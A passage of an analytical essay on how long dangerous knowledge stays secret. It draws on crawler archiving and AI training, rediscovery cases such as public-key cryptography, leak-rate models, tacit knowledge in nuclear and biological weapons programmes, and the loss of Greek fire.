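Since the 1990s, web archives have copied pages using programs called crawlers. Companies that train AI models now do the same, so there are more collectors. Crawlers copy pages without anyone first deciding that the contents are interesting, so a document can be copied even if few people know about it. Suppose ten crawlers each visit a page once every 30 days, at unrelated times. If a document is online for two days, each crawler has a one in 15 chance of copying it, and there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one does. If the document stays up for 51 days, as the Iraqi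 paper did, all ten will copy it.

Deleting the original page does not delete the copies others have collected. Some collectors keep their copies private, while others, such as the non-profit Common Crawl, give them away. A model trained on a copy may also absorb some of the information into its parameters, where there is no separate file to delete.

A language model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data than one that appears once. If a failed attempt to withdraw a text leads people to set up hundreds of mirrors, a model could therefore become more likely to learn the text, unless the developer removes duplicates or leaves the subject out of the training data.

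Withdrawing a report makes it harder to find, but AI models could undo much of that effect. To find a withdrawn report, a person has to know that it exists and be willing to search for it. Someone using a model only has to describe a problem, and the model may draw on the report without citing it. Unless the developer has trained the model to refuse, people who would have given up searching may get the information anyway.

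## Independent rediscovery and how long a secret lasts

Independent rediscovery can end a secret that nobody has leaked. Historians have collected many examples, but these don't show how often rediscovery happens, which we need to know to estimate how long a secret will last.

### Why discoveries recur

Sociologists call discoveries that several scientists make independently "multiples". Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says the history of science contains thousands of them. Some occur almost simultaneously, while in others a scientist unknowingly repeats what somebody else found years before, as happens when someone rediscovers a secret.

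Merton thinks discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once people have accumulated the necessary knowledge and tools and enough investigators are looking at the problem. These conditions held in early 1939, when the Columbia and Paris groups both found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Both groups had read about fission, had the equipment to detect neutrons, and wanted to know whether a chain reaction was possible. A government that hides a result usually leaves these conditions in place. Other countries can still read the earlier science and buy the instruments, and they often have the same reasons to want the answer.

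In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently. Merton points out that people have also kept rediscovering this pattern. Macaulay, Engels and Einstein all noticed it, and Francis Bacon had set down its main elements about 350 years before Merton wrote.

Henry Cavendish, a reclusive eighteenth-century English scientist, unintentionally tested how long unpublished results stay unknown. He left much of his work on electricity in private papers, most of which were not published until 1879. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an account of Merton's work, notes that other people made many of the same discoveries without knowing of his. In the early 1770s Cavendish measured how electrical force weakens with distance, roughly 12 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published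 the same law in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827. Few people were experimenting with electricity during this period.

Merton concluded that all discoveries are multiples in principle, so the ones that need special explanation are those that only one person made. Critics have objected that lists of multiples count loose matches. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in the 1960s that such lists confuse a general type of invention with the particular inventions that belong to it. The jet engine is a standard example of a multiple, but the engines that Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built in the 1930s differed in design. Such differences suggest that an outsider is unlikely to reproduce a particular blueprint line by line, but they do little to prevent others from acquiring a capability, since an attacker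 needs only one version that works.

*Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports another complaint, that the theory does not explain discoveries made only once. Merton's view is hard to test against these cases because publication usually stops other people from finishing the same work. Published science may therefore understate how often others would have made a discovery if the first one had been kept secret. The lists also do not show what share of all discoveries are multiples, as the blog (Roughly) Daily points out. If Ogburn and Thomas had drawn their 150 cases from 1,000 discoveries, the share would be 15 percent, but if they had drawn them from 100,000, it would be 0.15 percent.

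### If research never stops

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a much broader claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

Bostrom argues that short-term choices about research affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If nobody funds the direct route, people may reach the capability indirectly, or general improvements in instruments and understanding may eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. A ban on one line of research could therefore fail because of progress in any neighbouring line.

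He accepts that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop one that they could have. The conjecture also applies only if research does not stop everywhere. A ban on one dangerous subject would not make it inapplicable as long as scientists continued to work on everything else.

The conjecture gives no dates, so a secret could last ten years or ten thousand without contradicting it. It concerns capabilities rather than particular documents, and Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability without using it. The conjecture is a reason to doubt that anyone can withhold a capability forever while science continues, but a government planning for the next century needs an estimate of the delay.

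### Public-key cryptography

British intelligence developed public-key cryptography in secret, but others rediscovered it within a few years. Until then, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely to thousands of users was expensive. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it.

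James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, described the possibility of public-key cryptography in a secret report in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way for two people to agree on a key. The agency did not make their work public until December 1997.

By then the methods had been public knowledge for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and essentially the same method as Williamson's in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised essentially the same method as Cocks's. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had independently begun working on the problem in 1974. The general idea had stayed secret for about six years, Cocks's method for about four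 and Williamson's for about two.

Nobody has shown that a leak helped the Americans. They had computers, could read the same mathematics, and expected businesses to need secure communication over networks.

Three losses in about 12 combined years of secrecy give a rate of 25 percent a year, which is too high for secrets in general. The three inventions were closely related, so they hardly count as separate tests, and they are famous because other people found them. GCHQ may have other methods from the 1970s that nobody outside has yet discovered.

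### A bomb design from public sources

The American government once tested whether outsiders could rediscover how to design a nuclear weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) explains that four countries had nuclear weapons by the spring of 1964, and officials wondered which country would be the last, or "nth", to acquire them. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designed American weapons, therefore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design one.

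According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the experiment aimed to find out whether "a few capable physicists" could produce a credible design that would give a small country significant influence abroad. The physicists worked half time and could use only unclassified information. The laboratory had planned for the project to last one year but extended it.

The participants believed they had succeeded. National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) draws on interviews in which they recalled learning that their device, if built, would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to a later account by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that obtains declassified documents, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

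But nobody built or tested the device, and outsiders cannot check the design. The Nuclear Museum says two of the physicists, David Dobson and Robert Selden, judged their success partly by how people reacted to their briefings, which left civilian officials "stunned" and weapons scientists unsurprised. Two experts, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique of the design, but officials have blacked out so much of it that readers cannot tell how serious the objections were.

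Officials also withheld the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. Every item on it was already public, but the list was an attention hazard because a newcomer would have learned from it where to start.

The experiment shows how quickly capable people may rediscover something once they try, but not how often people try, which also affects how long a secret lasts. Dobson and Selden also had advantages over the scientists of 1940. They knew that a bomb was possible, they could draw on nearly two decades of released nuclear science, and they did not have to obtain the material for a weapon.

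### How often people find the same software flaw

Software flaws provide many similar secrets with known dates, which the history of science lacks. Intelligence agencies and criminals keep some flaws secret so that they can break into computers. A secret flaw loses much of its value when someone else finds and reports it, because the software's maker can then issue a fix.

Two studies in 2017 estimated how often different people find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined more than 200 secret flaws and the programs that exploited them. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a typical stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software. It found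 that 15 to 20 percent of flaws in browsers and the Android phone system were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

If these rates stayed constant, a stockpile of 100 flaws would shrink to about 56 after ten years at the RAND rate, and to between 11 and 20 at the higher rates. This difference could determine whether an agency should keep a flaw or report it.

The studies measured different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from a private group that had chosen them for use in attacks and presumably preferred ones that other people would struggle to find. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that people had reported to makers of popular software. Many researchers search this software, often for a reward, and they all turn to new code when it is released. Many also use similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws when they search the same code.

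Both studies also miss some rediscoveries, so their rates are too low. RAND could not count a flaw that a second intelligence agency had found and kept secret. In the other study, makers fixed many flaws soon after the first report, which left little time for anyone to find them again. Rates today are likely to be even higher than they were in 2017, because AI systems now search code as well.

Software is probably an extreme case, because anyone with a computer can search for flaws at little cost. A result in nuclear physics or virology may require a laboratory, and only a few dozen groups in the world may be able to look for it.

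### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

The yearly failure rate is the chance that a secret still intact at the start of a year is lost during it. If this rate, *r*, is the same every year, the chance that the secret survives *T* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>. For small rates this is almost exactly the exponential function exp(−*rT*). A secret with a rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a millennium. The table uses the exponential formula except in the 10 percent row, which uses the exact formula because the rate is too high for the approximation.

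| Yearly failure rate | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A secret has an even chance of lasting a thousand years if the chance of losing it in any given year is about 0.07 percent, or about one in 1,400. For an even chance of keeping all ten of a set of independent secrets that long, a government needs a yearly chance of loss of about 0.007 percent for each.

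The rate is the sum of two main risks, leaks and rediscovery. If each is 1 percent a year, the secret has about a 14 percent chance of lasting a century. Even if the government prevented every leak, the chance would rise only to 37 percent, because better security does not affect rediscovery.

The risk of rediscovery depends on how many groups are searching and how likely each is to succeed. If 1,000 groups are working on related problems and each has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the result each year, the combined risk is about 1 percent a year. It rises to about 10 percent if the number of groups increases tenfold, or if a new instrument makes each group ten times as likely to succeed.

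### How many people can keep a secret

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate the risk of a leak from the number of people who know a secret. He wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is close to *Np* when *Np* is small.

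Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals. Edward Snowden exposed the American surveillance programme PRISM in 2013, after it had been secret for about six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as people who might have revealed it. For the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he counted 6,700 people over 25 years. For unreliable forensic work at the FBI, he counted 500 people over six years. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated the lowest value of *p* that fitted.

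The estimated chance of exposure was about four in a million per person per year in both the PRISM and Tuskegee cases, and about 245 in a million in the FBI case. Grimes calculated that, at the lowest rate, no more than 125 people could know a secret if its risk of exposure over a century was to stay below 5 percent; at the FBI rate, the limit is two. For a secret to have an even chance of lasting a millennium, assuming no one rediscovers it, the limits are about 169 people at the lowest rate and two at the highest.

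Days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out a mistake in Grimes's model of groups whose members gradually die, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. In his graphs, the chance that the secret had already come out rose and then fell, which is impossible because the public cannot unlearn a secret. Grimes (2016) replaced the formula in *Correction* with one that adds up the risk over time. This did not affect his results for groups of constant size.

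The corrected formula can estimate the risk of a leak when nobody new learns a secret. If 1,000 people know it and live another 30 years on average, that is 30,000 person-years in which someone might reveal it. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance that none of them ever reveals it is about 88 percent. At the FBI rate, it is below 0.1 percent. A government that still needs the knowledge has to teach it to successors, which keeps adding to the risk.

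The correction did not change the data from the three scandals. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, argued that three cases could not support a general rate when the rate in one was more than 50 times that in the others. The journal's editor answered that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest. Grimes used that rate again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

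The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), objects that Grimes counted everyone in an institution as knowing its secret, although most staff would have known nothing. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the leak rate per person would be 100 times higher than Grimes estimated. Grimes chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators, but the low rate they produce is misleading when applied to a small group of people who actually know a secret.

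Hagen also argues that a leak does not always expose a secret. In 2006, an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described the company's cooperation with the National Security Agency, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study, which doctors had openly discussed in medical journals, before the public took notice.

This matters less for a weapon than for a scandal, because a whistle-blower has to convince the public, while a spy has to convince only one competent recipient. Fuchs passed information to the Soviet Union for years before he confessed in 1950, so a government may believe that a secret is safe long after its rival has it. But all three of Grimes's cases involved conduct that troubled people who learned of it, whereas someone who knows a dangerous genetic sequence may have strong moral reasons to stay silent. Grimes's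 figures therefore show roughly how risk grows with the number of holders, but they are a poor guide to the actual risk for any particular secret.

### The secrets nobody can count

Grimes estimated his leak rate using only secrets that came out. He acknowledges that this may make the rate too high, though he thinks his other assumptions more than compensate. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who points out that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are. Without a count of those secrets, it is impossible to say what share of all secrets has come out.

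The error can be large. Suppose 100 secrets each have a true yearly failure rate of 1 percent. About 39 will come out within 50 years, after lasting an average of 23 years. A historian who sees only those 39 might conclude that secrets last 23 years on average and fail at a rate of more than 4 percent a year. To estimate the rate correctly, the historian would have to divide the 39 losses by the total years that all 100 secrets were kept, including 50 years for each of the 61 still intact.

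Rediscoveries can be missing from the record as well. Between 1977 and 1997, outsiders had no way to know that American cryptographers had rediscovered what GCHQ was keeping secret, and if GCHQ had never released its papers, historians would still regard the American work as the first discovery. Two governments may also hold the same secret without knowing it. Unrecorded rediscoveries make secrets look more durable than they are, while the absence of secrets that were successfully kept makes them look more fragile, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

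### When the rate is uncertain or changes

The exponential formula assumes that a secret that has lasted 50 years is as likely to fail in the next year as it was when new. The risk is rarely this constant. It may jump when a cheaper instrument makes rediscovery easier, or fall as holders die or rivals lose interest. If the rate varies in a known way, the sum of the yearly rates can replace *rT* in the formula.

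Uncertainty about a secret's yearly failure rate raises its estimated chance of lasting a very long time. Suppose experts think the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The chance of lasting a millennium is 37 percent at the lower rate and practically zero at the higher one, so the estimate should be the average of the two, about 18 percent. Using the average rate of 1 percent would instead give 0.005 percent. Very small chances of long survival are therefore believable only if the rate is well established, and for hazardous knowledge it hardly ever is.

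The formula also treats every loss as equally bad. A second laboratory that finds a dangerous result may keep it secret, as Szilard wanted physicists to do, and a programmer who rediscovers a flaw may report it so that the maker can fix it. More people know in both cases, but nobody who wants to do harm has learned anything yet. To estimate the danger, a government would need to know how likely the next discoverer is to publish or misuse the result, and neither the lists of multiples nor the software studies measured that.

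## Tacit knowledge and whether weapons can be uninvented

Someone who rediscovers a withheld result may still lack the tacit knowledge needed to use it. That knowledge can die with the people who have it. Two sociologists have argued on these grounds that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. The documents would survive, but nobody would know how to turn them into a working bomb, and a country that wanted one would have to invent it again.

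### Learning by visiting

Michael Polanyi had political reasons for his interest in tacit knowledge. He feared that governments would take control of science, as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had, and in 1940 he joined others in founding a society to defend scientific freedom. Dennis explains in *The Less Apparent Component* that Polanyi thought tacit knowledge was so personal that no state could ever possess it.

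Physicists had already run into this problem in the 1930s. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, yet other laboratories often could not build one without someone who had worked at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None of them managed it from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had almost always visited a laboratory with a working laser, or had some other close contact with one. The scientists who built the first lasers could not have written better instructions, because they did not know which details were important. For example, the length of one wire mattered, but a circuit diagram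 does not show wire lengths.

Collins's study shows that competent scientists can fail to repeat a result even with a full published description. It does not prove that the visits caused the success, since a group keen enough to travel may also have been more skilled or better funded. The laser was also only a few years old, and manufacturers later sold similar ones ready-made.

### The case for uninvention

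In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi apply this idea to nuclear weapons. They argue that explicit knowledge, once widely copied, will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge lasts only as long as people practise and teach it. If governments stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, much of the tacit knowledge might be lost. There is no reason to expect recovering it to be easier than acquiring it the first time.

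Their first piece of evidence is the Los Alamos laboratory, whose founders underestimated the design work as badly as Wigner did. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, describes lectures from April 1943 in which new recruits heard the essential idea of an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for only 43 people, including five secretaries, but it came to need thousands. Most of the growth came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. Their theoretical work also depended on experience. Their early work on shock waves was too formal, and they gained much of their physical understanding by talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluid motion.

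The Soviet programme had far more than lectures to work from, including Fuchs's description of the bomb and a huge collection of stolen papers. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports in the safes of the office that handled them. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, and an official wondered why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that the material from Fuchs had not much reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

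More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a manual from memory. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but only partly knew how to make some of them. In 1944 officials had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for all British atomic work. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers. It took five years to copy the American bomb, longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

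These delays are weaker evidence than they first appear, because both countries also had to build reactors and chemical plants before they had any plutonium, and the British programme met with obstruction at home. Khariton also had reason to stress his own team's contribution over a spy's. The staff numbers are harder to explain away. If a good description had been enough, the teams that designed and assembled the bombs could have stayed small while other people produced the material.

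### Fifty designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s these laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated nuclear explosions, but the designers said that even these programs did not contain everything they knew. One said that the programs explained at best 95 percent of what happens in an explosion and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers considered a prediction fairly good if the measured energy came within 25 percent of it.

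Designers decided when to trust the programs using what they called judgment, acquired over years of comparing predictions with tests. One of them had tried to put it all into a secret textbook and given up. A new designer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

Few people ever completed this training. One interviewee estimated that there were about fifty good American designers in the late 1980s, and no more than eighty at the peak, around 1976. Dennis gives a figure of fifty for the height of the Cold War.

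Manufacturing also required judgment. When a part arrived with a scratch, someone had to decide whether it mattered, and designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Written specifications never covered everything, so workers learned to fill the gaps themselves.

With so few designers, the skill could disappear within a working lifetime. Suppose a country has 80 of them, spread evenly over 30-year careers, and trains no more. About 27 will still be working after 20 years, and none after 30. Retired designers could still teach for a while, but after 50 or 60 years nearly all will have died. This is roughly the two-generation gap that MacKenzie and Spinardi have in mind.

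The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 but kept its laboratories and weapons. A designer who was 35 when testing stopped turns 69 in 2026. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied the weapons scientists, describes older designers trying to train a new generation to maintain devices they cannot test. Even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team.

### Failed tests and successful ones

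The history of the Livermore laboratory seems to support MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. Livermore opened in September 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, and its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations between the two laboratories were too tense for easy collaboration. Livermore's first two bombs, tested in March and April 1953, both failed, and the first left its test tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and it had no success until March 1955.

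But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two bombs used an untried material, so experienced designers might also have failed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked. This is a problem for their argument, because none of those teams had judgment learned from tests of their own. A likely explanation is that the first bombs were large and had wide margins for error, while American designers spent the Cold War making weapons smaller and lighter, which left much less room for mistakes. If so, a long break would destroy the ability to make advanced weapons, but perhaps not the ability to make a crude one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their case, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. South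 Africa's programme did this to some extent.

The designers they interviewed also had something to gain. Governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, so designers who said that only tests could teach judgment were also defending their jobs. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* notes that tests were Livermore's main product, since other plants manufactured the weapons. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person at the laboratory who dissented in public. He told Congress that the stockpile could stay reliable without tests if factories remade old parts, but his plan still depended on the judgment of experienced designers.

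MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that a country starting again would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make. It could draw on skills from nuclear power stations and conventional weapons, unless that work had ended along with the bomb programmes.

### A material the United States had to relearn

The United States has lost and recovered part of this craft. Its factories stopped making a material code-named Fogbank in 1989, after producing enough for a type of warhead that its submarines carry. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank.

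In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that officials had kept few records of how Fogbank, a classified material used in W76 nuclear warheads, was made in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. The National Nuclear Security Administration spent $69 million on trying to make the material again, and the first refurbished warheads were about a year late.

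A Los Alamos account from the same year explains why the surviving records were not enough. When staff followed the old process with modern ingredients, the product was slightly different because newer methods removed an impurity that the original ingredients had contained. The workers of the 1980s had never realised that they needed the impurity, so they could not have taught this to their successors even if all of them had stayed.

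Fogbank shows that a country can lose a technique within 20 years even while it keeps its laboratories, budget and finished weapons. It also shows that a lost technique can be recovered, as American scientists had done by 2008. But they could compare new batches with old material, and the rest of the weapons industry was still running. A state returning to nuclear weapons after two generations would have neither advantage.

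### Whether the craft vanishes or changes form

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, doubts that the craft is disappearing. He finds that it has always been spread among engineers, chemists, machinists, computing specialists and others, not just a few dozen designers, and that each group's part changes form as the work changes. After testing ended, the laboratories put more effort into simulations, smaller experiments and the study of old test data, and their staff developed new kinds of judgment through this work. Like the designers, Sims works for an institution with an interest in the answer, though in his case the interest is in showing that the laboratories are still competent.

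The craft is spread over many specialties, many of which exist outside the weapons laboratories, so a ban on bombs would not end them. But a weapon needs all of its parts, and losing one obscure technique can hold up the whole weapon, as happened with Fogbank.

Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters but thinks its absence only slows a programme. Without it, a state should expect more early failures and higher costs. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982. This seems to have made little difference to its pace because its engineers still had to learn the craft, which they did.

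A simple model shows why trial and error favours states. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a newcomer has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right at any attempt. A group that can make only one attempt at each step has about one chance in 1,000 of completing the project. A group that can repeat a failed step until it works will finish, after an average of 20 attempts instead of 10. A state with money and time can usually repeat failed steps, but a small group hiding from the police has few chances to do so.

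States can also acquire the craft without reinventing it. Carrigan found that countries that built nuclear weapons hardly ever recruited foreigners, but sent their own scientists abroad for training, often in civilian nuclear power. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at the Argonne laboratory in the United States. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to stay at home and do peaceful work, while Russia went on training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. If civilian programmes stayed open through two generations of disarmament, much of the relevant skill would survive in them.

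For this reason, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of uninvention. He describes a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, and a country would have to take the whole system apart to uninvent the weapon. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but the parts of the system remain and people can reconnect them, and strong decline, in which the parts decay. A country that dismantled its bombs but kept the components, staff and plants could rearm quickly, though rearming would be much harder if it also gave up its reactors and fuel plants.

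Ritchie's example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, the armed forces offered no dedicated nuclear career, and expertise declined, though nobody had planned to abandon the weapons. The government eventually noticed and reversed the decline, which suggests that a state would have to keep wanting uninvention for decades to achieve it. Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee uninvention, since a disarmed state determined to rearm whatever the consequences could probably do so.

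Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people can give up nuclear weapons without forgetting how to make them. Physicists once worked on a rocket propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, and people dropped the idea without losing the knowledge of it. The argument holds for technologies that nobody wants, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that even one government or group still wants.

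### Biological weapons

Tacit knowledge matters even more when a weapon needs no rare material. Many pathogens occur in nature, and much of the information about them is public. If anything besides the law prevents small groups from using them as weapons, it may be the difficulty of the work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former weapons scientists, makes this case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She describes a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that was to produce an anthrax weapon. Its managers had documents and samples from a military site that had already made one, but they still needed several years and the help of specialists who moved from that site. Living organisms vary from batch to batch and respond to small changes in their surroundings, so written instructions transfer between laboratories less reliably than in much of engineering.

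Kathleen Vogel reached a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She studied the American scientists who announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence. Vogel found that they had depended on skills built up over years of work on the virus, and that their published methods did not convey those skills. Many commentators had taken the announcement as proof that anyone with the sequence could do the same.

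Both writers also discuss Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with university training in science. In 1993 it sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a building in Tokyo, and nobody died. Its members had used an animal vaccine strain that is harmless to people. The cult's later nerve gas attack killed more than a dozen people.

Lack of practical skill was only one of several causes of Aum's failure. The cult also had the wrong strain, either because it couldn't get the right one or because it lacked ordinary knowledge, and a better-informed group could have avoided this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself puts much of the blame on bad management and secrecy within the cult. The Soviet case shows the effect of tacit knowledge more clearly, because the plant had the right documents and material. But that programme aimed to produce industrial quantities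 for war, so its difficulties are weaker evidence about someone who wants only a small amount.

### Skills built into machines

The barrier has also fallen in some areas since the Soviet programme ended. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers then standardised the method and built it into a machine, so users now only need to learn to operate the machine. Companies sell many other techniques as kits, and some carry out procedures for customers or run them on automated equipment.

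Commercial kits and services also make weapons harder to uninvent. Once a company has turned a skill into a product, the skill can outlast the people who first had it, as long as someone keeps making the product. But kits and services also create a new place to impose controls, because a seller can refuse a customer, whereas anyone can read a published method.

Automating some steps can greatly raise a group's chance of success without removing the barrier. In the earlier model, suppose that kits and services raise the chance of success from 50 to 95 percent on six of the ten steps. A group with one attempt at each step then has about a one in 22 chance of completing all ten, up from one in 1,000. Nearly all the remaining difficulty lies in the four steps that nobody has automated. If those become as easy as the other six, the chance rises to 60 percent.

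Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND go further and say that people should stop assuming tacit knowledge protects anyone from biological weapons. According to a summary of their 2025 paper in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they break the supposed barrier into separate abilities and argue that an AI model can put guidance on each of them into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but used the internet to teach himself to make a bomb, working through unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey think his work was more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

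Breivik's case shows that a determined person can acquire practical skill alone, but he worked with chemicals, not living organisms, and he is known because he succeeded. Verbal advice is also different from skill. Someone learning to cycle can hear a perfect explanation of balance and still fall off, though a good coach who answers questions after each fall may help them learn faster. Brent and McKelvey based their conclusion on their own framework and on conversations with AI models. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work with and without AI help test that conclusion more directly.

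## Ancient and early modern techniques that were lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi expect the skills behind nuclear weapons to die out within about two generations if people stop practising them. Nobody has tested this, but older techniques have disappeared, including one state's secret weapon. These losses are evidence for lasting containment only if secrecy caused them.

### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, sprayed at enemy ships. A chronicler credits Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria, with inventing it in about 672, when Arab forces were setting out to take Constantinople. It helped the Byzantines defeat two Arab sieges, and they were still using it in 1099 against a fleet from Pisa.

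The Byzantine state deliberately guarded the secret of Greek fire. The tenth-century emperor Constantine VII told his son never to reveal how to make it, and warned that a flame from heaven had killed an official who took a bribe to hand some over. The historian Alex Roland argues in *Secrecy, technology, and war* (2017) that the Byzantines compartmentalized knowledge of the weapon's parts, which included the liquid, the ship, the equipment that projected the liquid and a trained crew.

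The Byzantines kept the secret of Greek fire even after enemies captured their equipment. In 814 the Bulgars took 36 of the tubes that sprayed it and some of the liquid, but could not use them. Arab forces captured a complete fire ship in 827. They had their own petroleum weapons, which they threw by hand or from catapults, but they never copied the Byzantine method of spraying. Muslim navies learned to stay out of range and to protect their ships with hides soaked in vinegar.

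It is unclear how the Byzantines lost Greek fire. No account confirms that they used it when crusaders attacked Constantinople in 1203. The people who knew the secret may have died without passing it on, but the empire had also let its armed forces decline for about twenty years. The Conversation suggests that the Byzantines either lost the technique for projecting the flame or lost control of their sources of crude oil. If they ran out of oil, we can learn little about secrecy from the loss. If the knowledge died out, secrecy probably contributed by keeping the number of holders small, although the emperors only meant to keep Greek fire from their enemies.

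Even so, the Byzantines seem to have kept the most important part of the secret for about 500 years. This may have been luck. A secret with a 1 percent chance of getting out each year has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years, but if medieval states had 150 such secrets, about one would have lasted that long. The Byzantine secret is famous because it lasted, so its survival is weak evidence that it was unusually safe.

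Nobody has recovered the recipe for Greek fire, though most modern scholars think the main ingredient was petroleum. In 2002 the historian John Haldon built a full-size projector for a television programme, and it threw burning oil up to 15 metres. His team changed its original design because the tank could not hold pressure safely, so the Byzantine equipment may have worked differently. Modern armies developed flamethrowers and napalm without knowing the Byzantine method.

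### Damascus steel

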